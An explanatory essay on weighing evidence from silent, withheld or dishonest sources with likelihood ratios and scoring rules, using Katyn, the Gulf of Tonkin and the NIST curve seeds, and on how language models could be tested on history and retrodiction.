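Suppose the village's burial register is missing. The investigator estimates that it would be missing with probability 0.6 if the regime were guilty and 0.2 if it were innocent, because clerks sometimes lose registers. The gap therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 50% probability of guilt to 75%. If a fire destroyed the whole archive, the register would be gone whether or not the regime was guilty, so its loss has a ratio of 1. The fire itself might be evidence. If guilty regimes' archives burn down three times as often as innocent ones', the fire has a ratio of 3, and the loss of the register adds nothing to it.

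A register that survives but records no burials that week is evidence against a massacre. The philosopher Timothy McGrew has worked out how strong such an argument from silence is. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out the three questions that McGrew asks:

- If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it?
- If he noticed it, how probable is it that he recorded it?
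- If he recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know about it?

Multiplying the three answers gives roughly the probability, *e*, that historians would have a record of the event if it had happened. If nobody would have recorded an event that never took place, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *e*) in favour of "it didn't happen". With three answers of 0.9, *e* is 0.73 and the ratio is 3.7, so the probability that the event didn't happen rises from 50% to 79%. With three answers of 0.67, it rises only to 59%.

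Silence is even weaker evidence when it is second-hand. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias didn't know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. But if Papias did know them, we would learn of it this way only if he and Eusebius each noticed the fact and recorded it, and both records survived. Milstead finds that if each of these six steps has a probability of 0.6, Eusebius's silence raises the probability that Papias didn't know the gospels from 50% to only about 51%.

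The ratio has no upper limit, because *e* can be very close to 1. Wallach's *Inference from absence* (2019) reports McGrew's view that *e* is seldom that high for historical texts, since there are so many reasons for a text not to mention something. It is higher in archaeology. Wallach compares a fossil hunt with a 10% chance of finding a trace that exists and a careful excavation with an 80% chance. He also assumes a 10% chance that a stray object from the period is present even if nobody lived there. The ratio for finding nothing is then 1.1 in the fossil hunt and 4.6 in the excavation.

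In the 1930s the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, which scholars generally identified as the biblical city of Ai. She found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, which convinced many scholars that Joshua's conquest of the city had not happened. A larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her result. In the massacre case, finding no graves is strong evidence if a team has dug where the witnesses placed them, but weak evidence if someone has only walked across the field.

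### Evidence that a government withholds

A regime may refuse to release a record that could clear it. Milgrom's economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who knows facts about a product's quality and wants to sell the buyer as much as possible. The salesman can hide a fact but can't misstate it. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by acting differently, the buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad, and the salesman reveals everything that matters.

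Suppose a regime's army keeps an ammunition ledger, and an investigator thinks it equally likely that 0, 100, 200 or 300 rounds are unaccounted for. If regimes never released such ledgers, she would assume the average, 150. A regime missing 0 or 100 rounds would then look better if it published. Once she expects that, silence points to 200 or 300, an average of 250, so a regime missing 200 would publish as well. Only a regime missing 300 has nothing to gain from publishing, so if the regime withholds the ledger, she can assume the worst case.

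In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always reveal the exact facts, so he hides something only if that leaves the buyer with an opinion at least as high as the facts justify. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. If he understands the salesman's strategy, his opinion is also correct on average, so it can't be too high in any single case either.

The result holds only if the ledger is impossible to forge and free to release, and the investigator knows that it exists and that the regime is holding something back. Investigators working with real archives often don't know whether anything has been held back. Milgrom suggests studying a case in which the buyer can't verify which facts the salesman has, but doesn't pursue it.

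Suppose a guilty regime never releases its ledger, and an innocent one releases it whenever it still has it. If 70% of innocent regimes still have their ledgers, an innocent regime has a 30% chance of staying silent. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 3.3, which raises a 50% probability of guilt to 77%. If only 10% still have them, the ratio falls to 1.1, because most innocent regimes are silent too. An innocent army may also keep its ledger secret because the ledger would reveal where its troops are, which weakens the inference in the same way.

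*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* applies similar reasoning to people who don't deny an unflattering claim. Their silence is evidence for the claim if they would like to deny it but are under some pressure to be accurate, because it suggests that they don't believe the denial. A regime that can lie without consequence isn't under that pressure, so its silence needs another explanation.

Milgrom also shows that when the buyer has time for only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that each of the rest is no better than the worst one he has seen. The model should read the five documents in a test dossier this way if a ministry picked them, but not if an examiner picked them to be fair, so the provenance note has to state who made the selection.

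### What the mistake costs in points

Suppose two models receive the three reports of the massacre, and the priest and the consul copied theirs from the refugee. One model notices the copying and answers 80%, while the other treats the reports as independent and answers 98.5%. Here are their Brier scores (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome) and logarithmic scores (minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened). Lower is better for both.

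| Answer | Brier, if it happened | Brier, if it didn't | Logarithmic, if it happened | Logarithmic, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 98.5% | 0.0002 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 4.20 |

If the massacre happened, the model that missed the copying gets the better score, but it does worse over many such dossiers. About 80% of the claims in them turn out to be true, so its average Brier score is 0.194, against 0.160 for the other model.

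Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks by predicting something other than what they expected. He wrote that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". His version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the range of the modern version.

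The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest probabilities, because it squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. Suppose a model's honest probability for a claim is 80%. If examiners used the plain difference, its expected penalty would be 0.32 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. With the squared difference, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists the logarithmic score as another proper scoring rule.

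The two scores sometimes rank two flawed models differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited data won't resolve such disagreements. If 91% of the claims turned out true, a model that always answers 98.5% would get the better Brier score, while one that always answers 80% would get the better logarithmic score. The logarithmic score penalises confident errors much more severely, so examiners who worry most about a model being certain of a falsehood have a reason to choose it. They should choose before they see any results.

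Neither score is informative on a short test. On ten unrelated dossiers like the one above, the model that ignores copying would get the better total Brier score about 38% of the time. Examiners would need about 75 dossiers for the expected gap between the models to be twice its standard error, the typical size of its random variation.

Measuring calibration takes even more items, because examiners have to group the answers by stated probability and check each group separately. In Brier's set of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters had given a probability of 0.8 or more. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 claims a probability of 0.8, usually between 72 and 88 of them will be true, which is only just precise enough to distinguish it from a model whose claims at 0.8 are true 70% of the time. Five such groups would take 500 claims. Splitting each controversy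 into ten claims doesn't solve the problem, because a model that relies on the wrong witness will get several of them wrong together.

A worked example by Kolassa shows how to separate calibration from the rest of a Brier score. It has 64 forecasts in five groups and an overall score of about 0.20, which breaks down into:

- 0.012 for the mismatch between stated probabilities and results, which is the calibration error;
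- minus 0.061 for how well the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones;
- plus 0.249 for the unpredictability of the events themselves, which is the same for every forecaster.

A model that discounted every government statement equally might do well on the first part, but it would gain little from the second.

### Objections to the numbers

The most obvious objection is that the likelihoods are made up. Nobody has counted how often guilty regimes deny massacres, for example. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose criticism Wallach discusses, argues that evidence from absence is usually not objective, because its likelihoods rest on background assumptions that scientists disagree about. Most testimony is not objective either, for the same reason.

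Hunt and Mostyn (2019), writing about how judges decide facts, defend simple probability models as "therapeutic", meaning they expose errors in reasoning. In one of their examples, a judge considers three rival explanations and thinks each is less than 50% likely. None of them, not even the most likely one, is then proved on the balance of probabilities. A judge who thought only in words might easily miss this.

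Rough numbers also show which guesses matter. If the probability of a denial is between 0.9 and 1 for guilty and innocent regimes alike, the denial can only move an even chance to somewhere between 47% and 53%, so the exact figure isn't worth arguing about. The guess about the missing register matters more, because a ratio of 1.5 would raise an even chance to 60% and a ratio of 6 would raise it to 86%. A model that gives this range is more useful than one that reports 75% as if it were a measurement.

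Grading sources instead of assigning probabilities still involves guesswork. Many intelligence services grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources* cites a report that most sources get B2, a grade that makes the information seem valuable without making the analyst seem gullible. The system has no rule for combining the letter with the number.

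*Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* raises a deeper objection in defending Hume against the philosopher John Earman's Bayesian critique. It argues that Hume's way of weighing evidence was never mathematical and belongs to a tradition that goes back to Roman law. That may be right about Hume, and a historian can reason well without numbers, but a calibration test can only score a model that states a probability.

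People can also disagree about priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. The regime's admission raises a prior of 50% to 98%, but a prior of 10% only to 85%. Examiners can state the prior in the question, or ask the model for each source's likelihood ratio, which two readers can agree on even if their priors differ. Enough strong evidence will also bring their probabilities close together, unless one of them started at zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

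Strong priors have led intelligence analysts to discount contrary evidence. According to Tucker, American intelligence had good reason to suspect that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because Iraq had used them before, but failed to lower that probability when contrary evidence arrived. Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's 1973 attack.

A final objection is that historical events happen only once. The philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, doubted that anyone could find an objective probability that a historian would know of a report of a one-off event. Milstead responds by using the highest and lowest values that a reasonable person could accept. Tucker replies that a subjective probability isn't arbitrary, because people can give reasons for it, and that frequencies are a poor guide to testimony. An enemy can build up a source's record by feeding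 an analyst many true but trivial reports, and then use that source for one big lie.

A model's probabilities can be scored even when each event happened only once. Examiners can collect claims about a hundred different events and count how many of the claims that the model put at 80% turned out to be true.

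## Controversies settled by later records, and predictions about unopened ones

Scoring a hundred claims about different events requires a hundred events whose truth later came out. Three examples are the Katyn massacre, the Gulf of Tonkin incident, and a puzzle about the numbers behind a cryptographic standard. In each case, a careful reader could have reached a sensible probability before the decisive evidence appeared.

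### Katyn

On 13 April 1943, Berlin radio announced that German forces had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in western Russia, and said the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, had shot them in the spring of 1940. The Soviet government replied two days later that the Poles were prisoners doing construction work in the area, and that the Germans had captured and killed them in 1941. After the Red Army retook the area, a Soviet commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko reopened the graves. In its report of January 1944, the commission blamed the Germans and cited papers from the bodies with dates as late as June 1941.

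Both governments had strong reasons to lie. Germany wanted to split the alliance against it, and it exaggerated the number of bodies, announcing about 10,000 when its own exhumations found a little over 4,000. The Soviet Union had captured the officers in 1939 and needed its allies. Each side controlled the site while its own experts worked there, so each could have planted or removed papers.

The date of the killings would show who was responsible, because Soviet forces held the forest in the spring of 1940 and German forces held it from July 1941. A careful reader would look for dated evidence that nobody could have planted in a grave. The prisoners' families had such evidence, since letters from the camps stopped in the spring of 1940. Polish officials had also asked Moscow about the missing men long before the graves became known. In December 1941 Stalin told the Polish prime minister,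 Władysław Sikorski, that the men might have fled to Manchuria. He did not say that the Germans had captured them, and Moscow offered that explanation only after the Berlin broadcast.

Some invented numbers show how much this delay matters. Suppose a guilty Soviet government had a 0.8 probability of saying nothing until 1943 about the Germans capturing the men, and an innocent one had a 0.05 probability. The silence then has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of Soviet guilt. A reader who put Soviet guilt at 25% because she was wary of Nazi propaganda would raise it to 84%. If Moscow could easily have lost track of the men during the retreat of 1941, the probability of silence from an innocent government might be 0.2, and her estimate would rise only to 57%. She would then need the evidence of the letters to raise it much further.

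The graves contained German cartridges, a genuine clue that wrongly suggested German guilt. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, complained about them in his diary. The manufacturer had exported such ammunition to eastern Europe before the war, so the NKVD could have used it too. A reader who didn't know about the exports would have given the cartridges far too much weight.

Some people reached the right answer without Soviet records. Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, concluded in a confidential dispatch of May 1943 that the Soviets were probably guilty. A committee of the US House of Representatives agreed in 1952.

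The Soviet government admitted responsibility in April 1990, and in October 1992 the Russian government released the central documents. They include a proposal to shoot the prisoners, written by the NKVD head Lavrenty Beria and signed by Stalin, and the Politburo's decision of 5 March 1940 to do so. A 1959 note by Alexander Shelepin, the head of the KGB, puts the number of dead at 21,857, most of whom the NKVD had killed at sites other than Katyn. The German figure of 10,000 was therefore too high for the Katyn graves and too low for the whole operation. The documents also mean that the Burdenko commission's papers from 1941 must have been forged or planted, since the men who supposedly carried them had died a year earlier.

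A good test item on Katyn would separate the question of who shot the men in the forest from the question of how many victims there were in total. The evidence available in 1944 made it highly probable that the NKVD had shot the men, but it gave very little basis for estimating the total.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes, and on 7 August Congress passed the resolution he later treated as his authority for the Vietnam War. North Vietnam acknowledged the first attack but denied the second.

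Johnson's administration wanted support from Congress three months before an election. It was already hiding that Americans were directing South Vietnamese raids on the northern coast; Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that the navy knew of no such raids. North Vietnam had a reason to deny an attack on ships in international waters, but its denial was more credible than one from a regime that denies everything, because it had just admitted to a similar attack.

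A careful reader could have reached different conclusions in different years. In August 1964 the public had little except official statements, and a reader might reasonably have thought a second attack likely. Officials had better evidence. Within hours, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, had cabled that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". He suggested that freak weather had affected the radar and that the sonar operators had been overeager, and asked for a full evaluation before any further action. Senators discussed his doubts at a hearing in 1968. In 1984 James Stockdale, a navy pilot who had flown over the destroyers that night, published a memoir saying he had seen no enemy boats.

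In 1968 McNamara answered that intercepted North Vietnamese messages proved the attack had happened. Outsiders couldn't read the messages, and the government had an innocent reason to withhold them, because publishing them could reveal which codes the Americans had broken. It would have been too hasty to assume the worst about anything withheld, but taking McNamara's word meant trusting him to choose and interpret the evidence fairly.

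Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), re-examined the messages the agency had intercepted and published a study in its internal journal, which the NSA declassified in 2005. He concluded that there was no attack on 4 August, and that the North Vietnamese boats were salvaging vessels damaged two days earlier. Reports to senior officials had left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts, and the omitted ones contradicted the claim of an attack. Hanyok also couldn't find the Vietnamese original of a crucial message that officials had relied on in translation.

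Examiners could turn Hanyok's finding into a two-stage item. The model would first read only the intercepts that reached senior officials in 1964, with a note on who had selected them, and then read the rest. A good reader should start with a moderate probability that the attack happened, because the intercepts were selected, and lower it sharply after the second stage. Hanyok did not show that Johnson or McNamara had ordered anyone to slant the intelligence, so examiners could not use his study to score a claim that the president knowingly invented the attack.

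### The curve seeds

The third controversy concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which websites and software use to prove they are genuine. Each standard curve is an equation with fixed numbers in it. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of curves together with "seeds", arbitrary numbers that a scrambling function turns into part of each equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected the NSA had searched for seeds that produced curves it could secretly break.

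The suspicion had a basis, because the NSA had put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, cites a 2015 counterargument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. They argued that to exploit a weakness in the curves, the NSA would have needed to know of one in the 1990s that outside researchers had failed to find in more than 15 years. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described how someone with enough freedom to choose seeds could have targeted a hypothetical class of weak curves. A careful reader would have given a backdoor a low but nonzero probability.

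The best available testimony came from Jerry Solinas, a long-serving NSA employee. He recalled making the seeds from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". His colleague Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, couldn't remember the details, and nobody could find archives. Solinas had died by the time Valsorda announced a reward for the original sentences in 2023.

In October 2026 an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, so the sentences never existed. The NSA had started the generator from the computer's clock, and it produced candidate seeds until one gave a valid curve. For the widely used curve P-256, it started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

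Valsorda wrote his own program and reproduced the seeds. Taking the first 7,000 or so candidates from every second of 1997 and 1998 gives about 440 billion seeds, out of roughly 10^48 possible ones, so a coincidence is out of the question. Unlike the records on Katyn and Tonkin, this answer key doesn't depend on trusting an archive or a historian, because anyone can run the program.

The clock also limits what the NSA could have done. If the agency had been free to choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options. The method that Bernstein and Lange described needed around a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out that method. However, the generator produced roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and he found no good explanation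 for why the others were dropped.

Solinas had a motive to clear his employer, but the simplest explanation is that he misremembered. He hedged his account, saying "I believe" and "something like that". He was wrong about the method but right about the date, as the seeds for most of the curves come from 1997.

His recollection did harm by leading people to consider too few explanations. *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) carried the argument that a believer in the conspiracy would be certain nobody could find a sentence behind the seeds, and that finding one would be a devastating blow to the theory. Nobody found one, so the believer's prediction came true although the theory was false. Suppose a reader had given a 60% probability to the seeds coming from a sentence, 10% to a backdoor and 30% to some other explanation. If searchers had a 50% chance of finding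 a real sentence, their failure would change these figures to 43%, 14% and 43%. A reader who had considered only the first two explanations would have moved all the probability lost by the first to the backdoor. Examiners should therefore let a model answer "neither" and include items where that is correct.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the Anthropic employee who posed the problem did not mention the sentence theory. Claude took under half an hour. It is unknown whether leaving out the theory helped, but examiners could easily test this by including Solinas's recollection in half the runs and seeing how many of those still reached the clock explanation.

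### Why settled cases are a skewed sample

The official accounts of Katyn and the Gulf of Tonkin were false, but the NSA turned out not to have rigged the curves. Three cases are too few to estimate how often governments lie. Three hundred would be enough, but the estimate could still be wrong because how a dispute gets settled often depends on who was lying.

Suppose there are 100 disputed government denials, and half of them are false. New evidence eventually exposes 40% of the false ones but confirms only 10% of the true ones, because an archive may contain an order for a massacre but rarely contains proof that no one gave one. The settled cases then consist of 20 false denials and 5 true ones, so 80% are false, compared with 40% of the 75 unsettled cases.

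A model that learned from the settled cases might give every denial an 80% probability of being false. Its average Brier score would be 0.16 on the settled cases and 0.40 on the unsettled ones. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25 on both. The test would therefore reward the model for an approach that does worse than always answering 50% on the unsettled cases, which are the ones people most want answered.

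The skew can also run the other way. Shelepin's 1959 note recommended destroying the files on the Polish prisoners. If officials had also destroyed the 1940 order, Katyn might still be in dispute. When a government destroys all its records, its case never enters the collection, so the settled cases overrepresent dishonest governments that kept their records. They probably also overrepresent famous events, because people kept investigating those.

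If examiners knew the rates of 40% and 10%, they could correct the bias by counting each confirmed denial four times as heavily as each exposed one. But nobody knows these rates, because estimating them would require knowing how many of the unsettled denials are false. It helps to include cases where the official account held up, but examiners still have to guess how many to include.

A better approach is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. An examiner could take every file that an archive will open next January, ask the AI what each contains, and score every answer once the files are open. The sample would then not be skewed towards cases where someone had already found a scandal. Some skew would remain, because governments tend to hold back their most sensitive files for longer.

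### Testing predictions about unopened records

A retrodiction is a prediction about the past by someone who hasn't yet seen the evidence that would check it. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that historians make such predictions openly and score them. Gill and Trachtenberg's co-authors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for testing expert forecasters. They argue that historians already make retrodictions without labelling them. One historian, for example, concluded that Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt had effectively disposed of Britain's First World War debts to the United States in 1940. British and American archives later showed that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

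Stating a prediction in advance also protects against hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe after the fact that they had known the answer all along. Gill and colleagues describe four methods:

- **Predictions in an article.** Authors add a paragraph or an online appendix that lists what they expect closed records to show, with their confidence and their reasons. The political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did this for Soviet policy at the end of the Cold War. Somebody else still has to do the checking.
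- **Pre-registration.** A historian reads the available evidence, publishes a report of predictions, and only then visits the archive or interviews the witnesses.
- **Checking old books.** Researchers look for retrodictions in published work and compare them with records that have since opened. Anyone can do this, but the old claims are often vague, and their authors seldom said how confident they were.
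- **Tournaments.** Organisers ask many people about records that the organisers have seen and the participants haven't.

In the proposed tournament, the organisers collect recently released documents and write a short description of each one's context. Participants then predict what the documents show, choosing from a few options or answering freely. The organisers record each prediction with its explanation, assumptions, method and confidence, and then score the prediction. The contest could take place online or at a conference and include social scientists and non-experts as well as historians.

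Tournaments can produce far more predictions than the other three methods, which makes it easier to tell skill from luck. The proposal is modeled on a series of forecasting tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s, in which experts made nearly 30,000 predictions about world events. Experts who relied on one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight. Nobody knows whether the same difference holds for predictions about the past. In their December 2025 article, Gill and colleagues do not report anyone having run a retrodiction tournament, so the design has no results yet.

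Proponents of retrodiction tournaments answer three objections, one of which is that history is too unpredictable for retrodiction to work and that lessons from one case don't carry over to another. They reply that nobody can know this without trying, and that forecasting research has found that some people predict better than others. This reply is convincing on accuracy but weaker on whether skill in one case carries over to another. A tournament built from British cabinet papers would identify people who are good at predicting what those papers contain, and organisers would need a second archive to learn anything more general.

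Another objection is that historians already revise their work when new evidence appears, as Veronica Wedgwood did when she rewrote her 1935 biography of the Earl of Strafford. Gill and colleagues accept this but consider it rare, and they add that historians who change their minds seldom examine where or why they went wrong. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that an enormous amount of writing on the Soviet Union would have to be junked once the archives opened. Gill and colleagues would score that writing before discarding it, to learn which methods had produced the better guesses.

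Historians may also be afraid of being publicly wrong, but colleagues already refute their claims all the time, and honest mistakes are part of the work. That fear is hardly an obstacle to testing language models, because a developer can run a model through a thousand failed retrodictions without damaging anyone's career. A model could enter the same tournament as the historians and receive the same descriptions, so that its score could be compared with theirs. Using newly opened records also guards against answers that the model has memorised.

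Gill and colleagues expect many retrodictions to fail. They cite a study in which social scientists forecast trends such as depression and political polarisation in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic no better than a sample of ordinary Americans. They also advise historians to focus on predictions that have a reasonable chance of being checked, because wars have destroyed some records and some people never wrote anything down. This advice is practical, but it brings back part of the selection problem.

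Disputes with dishonest sources pose a further difficulty, because predicting what a document will contain is different from predicting what happened. In 1943 a well-informed participant could have predicted with near certainty that a Soviet commission would blame the Germans for Katyn. That prediction would have been correct even though the commission's report was false. Tournament organisers would need to ask two questions about each file, what it contains and what happened, and they could answer the second only if the file settled it.

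### What models have predicted so far

Three pieces of work cover parts of what such a tournament would ask of a model.

The largest study concerns the importance of documents. In *Predicting History* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues examined 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979. Government historians later chose 1,723 of them, about one in 1,100, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers asked whether anyone could have picked out those cables at the time. They were testing the philosopher Arthur Danto's claim that even a perfect observer couldn't know which events would become historic, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

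Their first method scored each cable on 22 labels, such as its secrecy level and whether it needed the president's attention. These labels reflected how important the cable had seemed to its author. The second method, a machine-learning program trained on the cables from 1973 to 1978, also used the text's subject matter. The researchers then tested both methods on the 1979 cables, of which the historians had selected 168.

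| Method | Cables picked | Correct picks | Selected cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' labels | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Trained program | 200 | 27 | 141 |

The trained program made far fewer false picks but still missed 84% of the selected cables. Some of its errors were arguable, since 83 of its 173 false picks dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones. One cable it ranked very low concerned a policy against hiring gay people. The cable looked like routine administration in the 1970s, but historians later saw it as part of the history of gay rights.

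For test-makers, the most useful result is that scores depend heavily on the mix of documents. When the researchers used equal numbers of selected and unselected cables, the authors' labels scored 0.86 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 (best) and accounts for both false picks and misses. On the full archive, the same labels scored 0.05. A dossier of five relevant documents resembles the easier, balanced set, so a model that handles it well might still fail to find those five documents among two million.

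The study's program, however, predicted what historians would consider worth publishing. This doesn't test judgement about truth, because historians could have good reason to publish a cable full of lies.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, tested whether models can fill in missing events. They took the idea from the scholar Saidiya Hartman, who uses carefully limited storytelling to address what archives leave out about enslaved people. They built timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing, much of which had never circulated widely. They then hid one event at a time and asked 19 models to describe it in a sentence, given the other events and the hidden event's date range.

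To avoid testing the models on answers they had already read, the researchers compared every sentence in the collection with the public training data of one family of models, OLMo-2, and removed the 21% of documents that overlapped substantially. They also kept only people whose names were rare in that data. They couldn't check commercial models this way, whose training data is secret, but OLMo-2 did not perform significantly differently from comparable unchecked models.

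GPT-5-chat scored highest, at 59.7%, and most models scored below 50%. The models did best on events such as a person taking up a job or position, averaging 44.8%, and worst on changes of opinion or state of mind, averaging 24.9%. They also tended to fail on the same events, and all 19 succeeded on only 2.2% of events. Averaging several models' answers won't remove an error they all make. GPT-5-chat is now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

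The percentages are also a loose measure of accuracy, because another program marked each sentence correct if it was similar enough to the true event. An undergraduate history student's judgements had set the threshold for similarity. An answer could pass while getting an important detail wrong. Models weren't penalised for confidently inventing events, and some prompts designed to encourage invention raised their scores. A test for disputed history would need to discourage invention.

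The closest thing to a successful retrodiction by a language model is a single case from November 2026. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes an anonymous sketchbook at Yale University whose 34 drawings record an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior. Humphries, a Canadian historian, had tried for years to identify the artist. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, he gave it the problem, which he expected to be impossible.

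Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model came to name the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, recorded that Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808. That fits the sketchbook's drawing of the Chaudière Falls, on the way west, which is dated 8 June. The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned a travel diary by Chabot, which survived on microfilm. It predicted that Chabot's diary would confirm its hypothesis.

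Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting resembled the captions in the sketchbook, and the dates and places matched. In an entry for 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had sketched at Fort St Joseph, and described the view of the fort that appears in the book. The prediction could easily have failed, because the diary might have been in a different hand or described a different route. Its success is therefore much stronger evidence than a persuasive argument from documents the model had already read.

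Humphries also tried Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Its agreement adds less than independent agreement would, since both models could have relied on the same published sources. The diary provided new evidence, and only the other model led Humphries to it. The confirmation still has gaps. Humphries knew what he hoped to find when he compared the handwriting, and Yale hasn't changed its catalogue. In a stricter check, an expert would try to match the captions against several diaries of the period without knowing which was Chabot's.

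In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) acknowledges that some readers disputed that the case represents what historians do, and he considers the criticism important. His original article conceded that the example was narrow but maintained that it represented historical research as a whole, because the model had read sources, formed a hypothesis on limited evidence and argued for it.

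The critics are right at least about disputes with dishonest sources. Nobody had lied about the sketchbook, no rival account named a different artist, and Chabot had no obvious reason to invent a sketch in his diary. The model had to search well and connect scattered facts, but it didn't have to decide whom to believe. One success can't show how often the model would confidently name the wrong traveller. A researcher could measure that by giving it fifty anonymous documents, recording the name and probability it gives for each before anyone opens the relevant archive, and publishing the failures along with the successes.

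## What history exams, propaganda tests and historians' own trials have found

Studies larger than the sketchbook trial have tested models on specialist quizzes, a school-leaving exam and long lists of official falsehoods. Most test recall, and only a few give the model a source to examine.

### What models knew in 2024

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these tests and one of the oldest. Its questions come from Seshat, a databank on about 600 past societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Seshat's 36,000 entries record whether a society had some feature, such as writing, and cite the scholarship behind the answer. The model had to choose between present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. "Inferred absent" covers some arguments from silence. For example, a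 historian might infer that a society had no writing if it left plenty of other remains but nobody has found any writing from it.

The team tested seven models in August 2024. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's scores on each of the four answers, so a model that always chose the most common answer would get only 25%. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 46.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did worst, with 33.6%.

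GPT-4 Turbo had difficulty telling evidence from inference, but it also often didn't know the basic fact. When it only had to choose between present and absent, it scored 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. That is 20% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 28% on the four-answer version. It also did worse on recent periods than on remote ones, falling from 55.3% for 8000–6000 BCE to 38.7% for the years after 1500 CE.

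In Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, Peter Turchin, one of the paper's authors, says it is surprising "just how bad these models were". He also says they did very poorly compared with humans, but no humans took the test, and a specialist in Bronze Age Crete might also struggle with questions about the law courts of medieval Java. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the answer key's 36,000 entries, although the team expects further review to change fewer than 5% of them.

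HiST-LLM gives the model no documents, so it tests only one part of source criticism, which is distinguishing what the evidence shows from what experts infer from it. Its scores are also out of date. The team hoped to test newer models, but no rerun is known. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in research, nobody had systematically compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with ordinary ones on historical tasks.

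### A school exam that includes sources

*Lost in Historical Time?*, the August 2026 study, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on history papers from the *matura*, the exam Polish pupils sit at the end of secondary school. Every model reached at least the 94th centile of human candidates. The papers, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, together contain 112 short questions accompanied by chronicles, maps, photographs or tables, and each paper also offers three essay topics. The models answered every question three times, in Polish, and wrote on every essay topic, whereas a pupil chooses one. An experienced examiner checked the marks against the official guidelines.

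Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while pupils averaged 44.1%. The two top-scoring models did about equally well on Polish and world history, but the other six did worse on Polish history, by up to 10.8 percentage points. The models were most reliable on questions that combined a picture with a text, which pupils tended to find hardest.

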